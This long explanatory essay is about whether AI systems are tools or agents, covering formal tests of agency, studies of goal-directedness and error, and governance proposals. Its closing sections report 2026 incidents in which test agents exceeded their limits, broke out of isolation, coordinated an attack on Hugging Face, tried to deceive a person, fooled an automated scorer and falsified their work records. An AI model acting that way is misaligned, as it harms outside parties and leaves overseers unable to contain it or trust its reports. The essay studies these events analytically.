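Karnofsky expected in 2012 that general AI would arrive as a tool. Eleven years later, a commenter in the web forum discussion *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought that Gwern was winning, because people were turning the new models into agents as fast as they could. The same commenter noticed that getting such an agent to do what its user intended was, with some caveats, about as hard as stating the intention in plain English. Earlier discussions had assumed that a programmer would have to write out the goal in mathematical form, but the user of an LLM can simply type a request.

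AI tools have been turned into agents because the cost was low and demand was high. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, says laboratories are trying to build agents because their users want them and they make business sense.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has the best-known measure of how much work an agent can do alone. A system's "50% time horizon" is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR estimated the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Later estimates were about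 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

METR considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its present set of tasks. To find the point at which a system fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that are long and hard enough for it to fail, and few of the present tasks are for the best systems. An estimate of "at least 16 hours" therefore can't show whether growth continued at the same rate. The horizon also measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the machine runs. Because it describes ability, it doesn't settle the disagreement between Gwern and Drexler, which was about what people would permit.

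Letting an AI system work unsupervised makes more sense when it can do longer tasks. Suppose an engineer hands over a task that would take her 3.5 minutes, spends two minutes checking the result, and has to do the work herself half the time. On average she spends 3.75 minutes, which is longer than doing the task without help. With a five-hour task, a 20-minute check and the same failure rate, she spends 2 hours 50 minutes on average and saves more than two hours. She only gets this saving if she leaves the system alone until the end, and a system that works for that long without approval of each step is an agent, whether or not it has goals of its own.

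The companies that build the models have gone furthest in automating their own work. Anthropic says that Claude writes most of the company's new code, and OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. Both companies sell agents, so they have an interest in making such claims.

Other companies have moved more slowly, and Amdahl's law suggests why their early gains can disappoint. Suppose agents triple the speed of coding at a software company, and coding is a third of the work behind each release. The company can release only about 29% more software, because testing, review and the other steps take as long as before. Gwern argues that such a company will soon want to automate those steps too.

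Gwern predicted the move from tools to agents better than Karnofsky did, though many agents still work with a person who corrects them, much as Drexler hoped.

### Whether anyone could have stopped it

Once LLMs could follow instructions, somebody was almost certain to build agents from them. Doing so takes some scaffolding, and thousands of people had the skill and a reason to try. How much authority people would give those agents was never as certain. Gwern insists only that the pressure to adopt agents will always be there, and he lists things that could slow or stop their adoption, including regulation, fear of rare disasters and the hacking of a whole fleet of drones at once.

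If Anyone Builds It makes the stronger claim that engineers can't keep an AI docile just by wanting to. Systems tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective. The site's example is OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test. If that is right, a company that sets out to build a tool may get something that behaves more like an agent. People would still decide whether to connect it to a bank's payment system.

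The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants governments to make part of that decision for everyone. He takes the letters of AGI to stand for autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). A system with one or two of these can be extremely useful and still leave people in control. A chess program is highly intelligent but narrow, and a chatbot that waits for approval is general but not autonomous. Aguirre would prohibit, at least for now, systems that combine all three at or above the level of the most capable people, and have developers build powerful tools instead.

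He accepts that the pressure in the other direction is enormous. Companies hope to capture a large part of the roughly $100 trillion that the world economy produces each year by automating labour, and governments fear that a rival will get there first. He considers both motives misguided, since he expects such systems to take power from their owners rather than give it to them. But a company that agreed with him and stopped alone would lose its customers to one that hadn't, so he relies on rules that bind all of them:

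- Developers would report, in a standard and verifiable way, how much computation they use to train and run their models.
- Law would cap both amounts, and security features built into AI chips would help to enforce the caps.
- Developers who combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if nobody was careless. Those who build more limited systems would be shielded from it.
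- The most dangerous systems would need extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before anyone developed or deployed them, with lighter rules for the rest.

Aguirre thinks enforcement is feasible because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. He says it would eventually require international agreements like those on nuclear weapons, and that the main thing missing is political will.

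A cap on computation can restrain general intelligence, which takes a great deal of computation to train, but it is an imprecise way to restrain autonomy. Adding scaffolding to a model uses hardly any extra computation, so a cap on training applies equally to tools and agents. A cap on the computation used to run models would at least limit how fast agents work and how many operate at once. If better methods produced the same ability with less computation, regulators would have to keep lowering the caps.

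The liability rule targets the combination that worries Aguirre, but a court applying it would have to determine how autonomous a system really is. A bank that wanted the lighter treatment could keep one officer to sign 600 files an hour and claim that its agent is only a tool.

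## How can one tell whether a system is an agent?

Timing the bank officer's reviews can show who really decides on the loans. It is harder to show whether the software has a goal, and the worry about misalignment depends on whether it does. Suppose the system keeps offering risky borrowers a year without repayments. If it is only repeating a pattern learned in training, the bank can solve the problem by forbidding the offer. If it is trying to raise its first-year score, it will look for another way, such as lending borrowers extra money to cover their first twelve payments.

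### The intentional stance

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) answers questions about beliefs and desires by asking what helps us predict behaviour. When we take what he calls the physical stance, we predict what a thing will do from what it is made of, as a cook does in predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. When we take the design stance, we ignore the materials and assume that the thing works as its makers intended. Anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but we need the physical stance to predict what it will do if someone pumps it full of liquid helium.

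We take the intentional stance when we treat a thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. Then we predict that it will do whatever would serve those wants if those beliefs were true. People play against a chess computer this way. Dozens of moves may be legal, but perhaps half a dozen are any good, and a player who assumes that the computer wants to win can ignore the rest.

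Dennett also gives this example: a woman learns on the telephone that her husband is bringing his boss home within the hour, and she asks him to buy wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. A Martian physicist who tracked every particle could predict this too, but only by calculating details such as how the car avoids a collision five miles away. Dennett thinks the Martian would still miss something real. People can order the same 500 shares with countless different movements of hand and voice, all of which express the same intention and have the same effect on the market.

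Daniel Dennett concludes that a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail, and that there is nothing more to having them.

### A goal for every behaviour

Some goal fits the behaviour of any object, which makes it hard to identify agents by their goals. Dennett himself raises this problem with the example of the lectern in his lecture room. If we assume that the lectern is rational, believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there, we correctly predict that it will stay put.

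He answers that this prediction gains us nothing, because we already knew that the lectern wouldn't move and chose its beliefs and desires to match. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* adds the useful condition that a goal should bring together behaviour that no single mechanism explains. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to different sights and smells, and no one chemical process covers exactly those cases. A thermostat does badly by this standard, because one simple mechanism explains everything it does.

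Dennett's answer doesn't remove a related problem, which is that several goals may fit a system's past behaviour equally well but imply different future behaviour. The game-playing agent that learned to run to the coin's usual place looked exactly like an agent that wanted the coin, until researchers moved the coin. As the forum post *grokking the intentional stance* points out, predicting what a system will do in unfamiliar conditions takes further assumptions about how it works inside.

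### Weighing a goal against a mechanism

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They compare two ways of explaining a record of what a system observed and did. A "device" follows a rule that links each input to an output, such as "turn right at a wall". An "agent" has a goal and usually takes the best available action towards it. The calculation goes as follows:

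1. List many possible mechanical rules and give each a weight, so that the weights add up to one. Work out how probable each rule makes the observed behaviour, and take the weighted average. Call it D.
2. Do the same with a list of possible goals. Call the result G.
3. Apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If the two kinds of explanation started out equally likely, then

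P(agent given the behaviour) = G / (G + D)

The weights ensure that an elaborate goal invented to match one particular record counts for very little. In the most general version of the test, each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves its weight, the same penalty that Scientist AI applies to long theories.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A robot in an office passes ten junctions and turns left or right at each. It might be heading for any of four rooms, each with a weight of 1/4, and a robot with a destination takes the shorter way 90% of the time. The mechanical rules are "always left", "always right", "alternate" and "turn at random". Each of these also has a weight of 1/4, and the first three hold 90% of the time. Suppose that all ten turns lie on the shortest way to the kitchen, and that they form no simple pattern of lefts and rights. The kitchen explanation gives

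G ≈ 1/4 × 0.9^10 ≈ 0.087

Among the rules, only random turning explains the record at all well, so

D ≈ 1/4 × 0.5^10 ≈ 0.00024

and the probability that the robot is an agent is about 99.7%. If the shortest way to the kitchen had been left at every junction, "always left" would have explained the record just as well as the kitchen did, and the answer would have been about 50%. Orseau and his co-authors place the thermostat in this position, because "switch on when it's cold" and "keep the room at 20 degrees" are about equally simple.

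Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Its possible goals were the four balloons. Each possible rule set its next move based on its last move and what was in front of it. The odds below follow from the likelihoods they report.

| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
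| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The roundabout trip was stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one because the balloon it reached was hard to get to, and a simple rule would seldom have led there. Neither explanation fitted the random walk well, but the test has to divide the probability between those two, which is a limitation.

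In another trial the triangle headed for one balloon but turned towards a different one before it arrived. The device explanation won when the list of agents included only those that stick to one goal, but the agent explanation won easily once the researchers added agents that occasionally switch goals. So the verdict depends partly on what kinds of agent the observer has thought of.

The answer also depends on how much the observer can compute. Someone with unlimited computing power could describe any agent as a device running a goal-seeking program, so the advantage of the goal explanation could never exceed the length of that program. The goal explanation is more useful to observers with ordinary limits. For example, the part of AlphaGo that picks a move without looking ahead is purely reactive, but a mechanical account of it would be an enormous list of numbers. "It wants to win at Go"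 is short and predicts a great deal. Orseau and his co-authors accept that every physical system can be described in both ways, and their test measures how much sense each description makes to a given observer.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes checking whether a system's physical workings are consistent with having rational beliefs about a particular decision problem and taking the best possible actions given those beliefs. This check doesn't involve comparing predictions and, unlike the Bayesian test, it looks inside the system. However, people and machines that pursue their goals clumsily would fail it.

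### Changing what actions lead to

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Agents* that good results alone don't show a goal. Their example is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. It stops water very well, but that is not why it is there. They object that Orseau's test looks only at what a system actually does, and so may mistake lucky behaviour for agency. The rock seems a slightly unfair example, since "it stays put" is a short mechanical description of what it does. The objection is stronger for a machine that replays the winner's moves from a famous chess game against an opponent who happens to repeat the loser's. The machine looks as if it wants to win, but it would carry on with the same moves if the opponent changed one reply.

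Kenton and colleagues therefore call a system an agent when it would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. A wider pipe makes no difference to the rock, but a firm that learns its customers have become more sensitive to price will probably change its prices.

Their worked example is an imaginary mouse in the middle of three squares. It can try to go left or right, but there is ice, and a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

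0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it tries to go left, the chance is 0.30. An experimenter can now change the set-up, with enough trials after each change for the mouse to learn about it:

- Put the cheese on the left 90% of the time. A mouse that wants cheese starts going left.
- Put the cheese back, but make the ice so bad that the mouse slips three times out of four. It should again try to go left, because that is now the best way to end up on the right.
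- Make the chance of cheese the same wherever the mouse ends up, and then change the ice again. The mouse no longer has any reason to respond to the ice.

The last change separates ends from means by showing that the mouse cared about its position only because of the cheese. Kenton and colleagues give a procedure for running such experiments on every part of a system. They prove that it finds the agents and their goals under certain assumptions, such as that the agents always respond in the best way and can find out about each change. Real systems will satisfy these assumptions only roughly.

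### A thermostat, a route planner and a coding agent

If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, and the room gets colder. Kenton and colleagues don't count the thermostat as an agent because it doesn't adapt to what its switch does. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have wired the switch the other way round, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent by their definition.

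A route planner gives a mixed result because it adapts to changes in where its routes lead but not to how drivers respond to its directions. If it receives news that a bridge has closed, it suggests another way. But if drivers start to take a wrong turn whenever it sends them through a certain junction, it keeps recommending the junction, because it scores each route as if the driver will follow it. Its engineers might notice the late arrivals and change the scoring, and then the planner and its engineers together would be adapting to drivers too.

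A coding agent can adapt to a change without its developers' help if it can read about the change. For example, if the command that used to run a program's tests now deletes them, and the manual explains this, a capable agent will consult the manual and use a different command, even though nobody has retrained its model. But it can't adapt to changes it has no way of discovering. If its user secretly discards every program longer than 500 lines, the agent will keep writing long programs until its developers find out and train it to write shorter ones. Determining whether such an agent adapts in order to pass the tests or to produce a program that works requires experiments.

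According to Kenton and colleagues, most systems trained by reinforcement learning are more like a thermostat. Their policy is fixed when training ends and would change only if someone retrained the system under new conditions. The researchers therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces.

### Where the system ends

This distinction has practical consequences for the bank. Suppose its loan system has only a habit of offering a year without repayments. An auditor who examines the software alone can truthfully report that it isn't trying to raise its score. The bank forbids the offer, and the habit stops. A year later, engineers retrain the system on the same score, and it learns to lend borrowers their first twelve payments instead. The auditor had drawn the system's boundary too narrowly, leaving out the training process, which was adapting to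 the score all along.

Kenton and colleagues found a similar gap in a proposal for safer recommendation systems. The proposal was to score a system on the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of on real clicks, so that the system would have no reason to change the user's opinions. But developers commonly build such a model from records of what people clicked on. If people began to react differently to what they saw, the model would change, and then the score and the recommendations would too. So if building the model counts as part of the system, the system is adapting to its own influence on people.

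The number of agents can also depend on where the boundary is drawn. In a common form of reinforcement learning, one component, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another, the actor, uses those predictions to choose actions. The system can be described in detail as two agents, an actor whose goal is a high score from the critic and a critic whose goal is accurate prediction, or more coarsely as one agent whose goal is reward. Both descriptions are accurate, but a modeller who treats only the critic as an agent can wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence its reward.

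*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that people can decide whether something is an agent only after settling what belongs to it, what counts as the cause of its actions, what counts as pursuing a goal and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. For example, whether the route planner adapts to the closed bridge depends on how one treats traffic news. If the news is just another input to a fixed rule, like the temperature reading in a thermostat, the planner never adapts.

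*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* calls these choices arbitrary, but someone with a particular decision to make has good reasons to prefer one option. If the bank wants to know whether it can stop an offer by forbidding it, the boundary should go around the software now in use. If it wants to know whether next year's version will be safe, the boundary should include training. Once the boundary is fixed, what happens when someone changes the consequences is a matter of fact. Similarly, Dennett held that people are free to adopt his intentional stance or not, but that whether it predicts anything is an objective matter.

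### Degrees of agency

Dennett thought there was "no magic moment" at which a thermostat would turn into something with real beliefs. He imagined engineers improving a thermostat step by step. They give it an eye that recognises shivering people, and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is cold. They let it choose its fuel and find the cheapest supplier. A simple thermostat could just as well control the water level in a tank. But each addition ties the device more closely to heating a particular room, and it becomes more natural to say that it has beliefs about that room.

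Some researchers have therefore stopped looking for a dividing line and measure agency along several scales. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, name four characteristics that make a system more of an agent, especially in combination:

- Underspecification: it can reach a goal without instructions on how to do it.
- Directness of impact: its actions affect the world without a person in between.
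- Goal-directedness: it behaves as if its makers had designed or trained it to achieve some measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: its decisions depend on one another, or it makes predictions about the distant future.

Chan and colleagues compare two ways of preparing a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, chooses the papers, reads them and writes the summary. With a more agentic system, the person provides only the topic and loses the chance to say which papers matter. Autonomy alone doesn't make a system an agent. Many factory robots run for long periods with no operator, but Chan and colleagues don't consider them agents, because they work strictly within the factory and affect only the product they are making.

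In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) score systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Their examples include a Waymo driverless car and ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 without tools.

| Dimension | Score of 0 | Score of 5 | ChatGPT-3.5 | Waymo car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts only as its user dictates | Does everything without oversight | 2 | 4 |
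| Efficacy | Can only observe | Has almost full control of a physical environment | 2 | 4 |
| Goal complexity | Has no goal | Sets goals of its own and interprets vague ones | 3 | 4 |
| Generality | Can't do any task | Can do every human cognitive task | 3 | 2 |

The car drives itself through traffic and only occasionally needs a person's help. It has to balance safety, speed and comfort, and its mistakes can't be undone. The chatbot needs someone to start each task and check the result, and it affects the world only through the people who read its answers. But it can translate, give advice and write code, while the car can only drive. The car's scores add up to 14 and the chatbot's to 10, but the sums mean little because points of generality can't be converted into points of autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use the separate scores to match safeguards to systems. Autonomy indicates how closely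 people need to supervise a system, and goal complexity indicates how hard it is to check that the system is doing what they meant.

A system's efficacy score depends on how much it can change and where it acts. A system with modest powers scores 1 in a simulation, 2 if it works through people and 3 if it acts in the physical world. These categories suit cars and robots better than software. For example, the bank's system transfers £30,000 without anyone's approval but never touches a physical object, so it falls between two of them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the scale as a rough guide that may need different weightings for particular uses.

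The scores apply to a system as people have set it up, so adding scaffolding can change them. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) likewise treats language models connected to outside systems as borderline cases that depend on how they are connected. According to *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), the latest agents keep working over long periods and devise their own courses of action towards goals that are often vague or in conflict. Earlier programs had some of these properties, but having them all in one general-purpose system is new.

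### Consciousness and self-chosen goals

None of these accounts requires an agent to feel anything. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition from *Discovering Agents* and describes it as functional, meaning that it concerns what a system does and not whether it has experiences. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't require mental states like a person's either. A robot can find its way across a room without having beliefs about it like ours. Dennett applies the word "belief" more widely, but he too does so on the basis of predictable behaviour. Evidence that a machine is an agent is therefore not evidence that it is conscious, and people who doubt that machines are conscious have no reason on that account to think they can't pursue goals.

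Researchers have disagreed more about whether an agent's goals must be its own. Among the definitions that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collect, one from 1997 says an agent pursues "its own agenda", while one from 1999 requires only that it meet the objectives of its design. The formal tests fit the second definition, since neither the Bayesian calculation nor the experiment with the mouse depends on where a goal came from. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, the ability to generate goals marks the highest level of goal complexity, but a system can be an agent several levels below it.

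The loan system can be an agent even if it only does what the bank trained it to do, and calling it an agent doesn't free the bank from blame. Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from responsibility for this reason. They compare the developers and companies behind such systems to an employer who is liable for careless hiring when an employee causes harm.

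## Do present AI systems pursue goals?

Present AI systems often pursue the goals people set for them, and some have pursued those goals much further than anyone wanted. But they don't always try hard, and it is less clear whether they have lasting goals of their own. The main experiments on this used models from 2025 or earlier, but two incidents in July 2026 provide evidence about newer ones.

### How hard models try

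If the bank's loan system reads only the first page of each set of accounts, the bank will want to know whether it can't read the rest or just doesn't. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate ability from effort. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use the resources and capabilities it has to achieve a given goal, and they measure it like this:

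goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

A model that acts at random scores 0, and one that makes full use of its abilities scores 1. A weak model can therefore score 1 even if its work is poor.

The tests took place in a simulated world of blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements had a typical error of 10%. The researchers also asked the model only to estimate the height of one block, which showed how well it could measure when it had nothing else to do. They used those estimates to simulate the towers it would have built if it had measured equally well during the full task. In an invented example, if random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated towers 17 and the model's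 real towers 16.5, the model's score is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.75.

In the other tasks, models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. For the simplest version, they only had to give the best arrangement. A harder version required them to build the towers while a fifth of their actions went wrong at random and Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted the work. The hardest also required them to measure the blocks first. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025.

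Most of the models fell short of full effort, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, then built a poor pair of towers without doing so. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building towers to specification, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan what to build. Encouragement helped only a little. When told to "really go for it", Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers, but they remained well below what its abilities allowed.

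The models came out in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that effort is a fairly stable property of a model. But the experiment covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained a model to finish quickly and keep its answers short, so a carelessly built tower could result from a competing goal. They also couldn't test models that reason at length before acting, because those models kept inventing the results of their own actions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were of that kind, and they were persistent.

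### What models say they prefer

A goal that a model carried from one task to the next would be more worrying than one someone had just typed in. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, looks for such goals in the choices models say they would make across many scenarios. The researchers check whether a model's answers fit a utility function, which gives every outcome a number so that the model always prefers the outcome with the higher number. For example, a model that would save a bakery over a library, and a library over a cinema, should also save the bakery over the cinema. If it picks the cinema, no utility function can fit its answers.

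Mazeika and colleagues report that models' stated preferences become more consistent as the models become more capable. They conclude that models are developing value systems that nobody deliberately gave them, and that correcting a model's outward behaviour may not be enough to control it.

Critics object that a model's answers can shift with the wording of the question. A model might choose the bakery when the question lists it first and the library when the order is reversed, or choose neither if it can answer "no preference". Researchers can ask in both orders and average the results, but a model whose answer depends entirely on the order will then appear indifferent between the two, which counts as a consistent preference. Answers can also vary when the wording stays the same. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 the same question about being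 disconnected many times and got a different response almost every time.

Even if a model consistently says it prefers bakeries, that doesn't show it would act on the preference. Models learn from text written by people, most of whom have fairly consistent preferences, so a model that became better at imitating them would also give more consistent answers. Finding out whether it has a goal would require checking whether it favours bakeries during another task, such as ranking loan applications. But a preference could matter without being a goal in this sense, because if a bank asked the model to choose between two applicants, its answer would decide who got the money.

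Good behaviour doesn't prove that a system has good goals either. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with a misaligned goal may behave helpfully because doing so serves that goal, so success at a task becomes weaker evidence of a system's goals as systems become more capable.

### Consistent and random errors

Hägele and colleagues study goals through mistakes. A system that pursues the wrong goal should keep making the same kind of mistake, whereas a system that is a "hot mess" will make different mistakes each time. The researchers give a model the same question many times and divide its error into two parts:

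error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around their own average. The share of the error that comes from scatter is the incoherence:

incoherence = variance / error

Suppose a bank asks a model four times how many of its loans will default, and the right answer is 10. The table shows the squared-error calculation for three possible models.

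| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 7, 9, 7, 9 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| 9, 11, 9, 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The model that always answers 7 is perfectly coherent but the least accurate. The model that alternates between 9 and 11 is the most accurate, and all of its error is random.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models on tasks that included hard science questions, general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 attempts at each question. They used somewhat different versions of the formula for different tasks. For software, for example, they recorded which automatic checks each attempted repair passed, and measured how far that record was from passing them all.

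Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be because hard questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still more incoherent, although about as accurate on average as the shorter ones.

Giving models a larger budget for reasoning improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, so thinking longer doesn't necessarily make a model erratic. A model that takes unusually long over a question may already have gone wrong. Averaging several attempts helped much more. With o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged. Averaging can improve an estimate of a loan's risk, but it is of little use to an agent whose actions can't be undone, such as one that transfers money.

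Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models did better overall, but bias fell faster than variance as size increased, meaning that the models' choice of target improved faster than their reliability in moving towards it.

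Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the result will probably look more like an industrial accident than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because incoherence measures what share of a system's errors is random and doesn't measure how often the system succeeds. A chess program that won 99 of every 100 games and lost each remaining game in a different way would have very incoherent errors, but it would still be very good at pursuing a win.

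The tests also had clear right answers, and the researchers believe the models' training goals matched them. They worry that if developers train models on a badly chosen score, consistent errors would make up most of the total error as the models improve. The bank's first-year score is an example, because a more capable system would become more reliable at offering a year without repayments.

### Playing a character

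The varied answers about disconnection also fit the view in *Role Play with Large Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Murray Shanahan and two co-authors. The paper suggests thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. A model that has learned to continue all sorts of text can continue a conversation as a patient teacher or a scheming computer. In this view, any goals it displays belong to the character.

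One of their examples is the guessing game Twenty Questions. A person who plays it thinks of an object and answers questions about it. A chatbot may say it has thought of an object without having settled on one. If the user has it generate its final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, each consistent with its earlier replies. Similarly, Claude's replies about disconnection could be lines for slightly different characters, and it would be a mistake to pick one and call it what Claude wants.

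Whether a model has a goal or only plays a character that has one makes no difference to the immediate harm. If a model with access to a bank's payments plays a fraudster, real money leaves the bank. Shanahan and his co-authors make much the same point about a user whom a chatbot tricks into sending money.

Whether a goal belongs to a character or to the model affects what the system will do next. A character's goal lasts only as long as the text supports it, so a change of scene could end it, while a goal that training has built into the model should survive the change. The bank could test which kind its loan system has by telling it that it is a cautious old banker, without changing its score or its powers. If the reckless offers stop, the bank can fix the problem by rewriting the instructions. Otherwise, it will have to retrain the model.

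Reinforcement learning makes it harder to distinguish a model that plays a character with goals from a model that has goals itself. If developers reward a model for finishing thousands of different tasks, it may learn to play a character who finishes tasks in every context. For practical purposes, a model that always plays that character is much the same as one that has the goal of finishing tasks.

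By 2026 this had become a practical problem for people who test AI agents. An agent that believes it is in a fictional test may do things it wouldn't do to real people, and it may be wrong about whether the people are real.

### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) faced this problem in July 2026 while testing how well seven models could solve cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters to see the most the models could do. In 10 of 122 runs, agents exceeded the limits of the test and acted against real people and organisations.

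AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of its 35. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, which tried to deceive a real person who stood in its way. That person refused to cooperate, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

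According to AISI, the agents were trying to complete the task. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without exceeding the task's limits. But some agents exceeded those limits even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge within them. AISI can't yet say how far the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario, and describes the evidence as mixed.

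The incident also exposes a weakness in the incoherence measure. Count a run as 1 if the agent exceeded its limits and 0 if it didn't, so that 0 is the right answer. If this happens in a proportion p of runs, then

error = p, bias² = p², variance = p(1 − p)

and incoherence is 1 − p. For Mythos 5, p is 9/43, or about 0.21, so 79% of the error counts as random. (This treats the 43 runs as attempts at one task, although their set-ups differed.) By this calculation any rare misconduct looks incoherent, even if the agent works at it steadily for hours. The measure shows whether a system fails in the same way from run to run. It can't show whether the system was pursuing something within the run that failed.

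### The attack on Hugging Face

A larger incident had happened earlier that month at OpenAI, which was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Some of the agents broke out of their isolation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

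OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Roughly 700 took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

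In ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one particular weakness, but the benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the weakness doesn't allow it. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers that would count as proof of success. But they believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way, so they tried to fool the scorer.

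Early reports gave a simpler motive. In July, Fortune (2026) described the agents as looking for answers that would let them pass the test. But METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked, using any clues that Hugging Face's data might contain. The journalist behind the newsletter Platformer acknowledged that the investigation had corrected his account.

The agents knew the attack was outside their task, and METR says they recognised it as unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks. At least 20% of the agents in METR's data showed an interest in falsifying the records of their work, and about 7% managed to do so in small trials. In the cases METR saw, the agents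 wanted to deceive the scorer and gave no sign of trying to deceive people.

The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. METR warns that these agents made mistakes, and that their summaries may have been too charitable or may have exaggerated how well the attackers coordinated. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the account of what the attackers were thinking.

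### Three explanations of the attack

Someone who regards AI as a tool would start with OpenAI's decisions. The company tested powerful systems with reduced safeguards, gave many of them impossible tasks and failed to keep them apart. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that it also missed several warning signs in the weeks before the breach. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the guardrails on its commercial products would have detected the attack, which suggests that ordinary precautions could have limited it.

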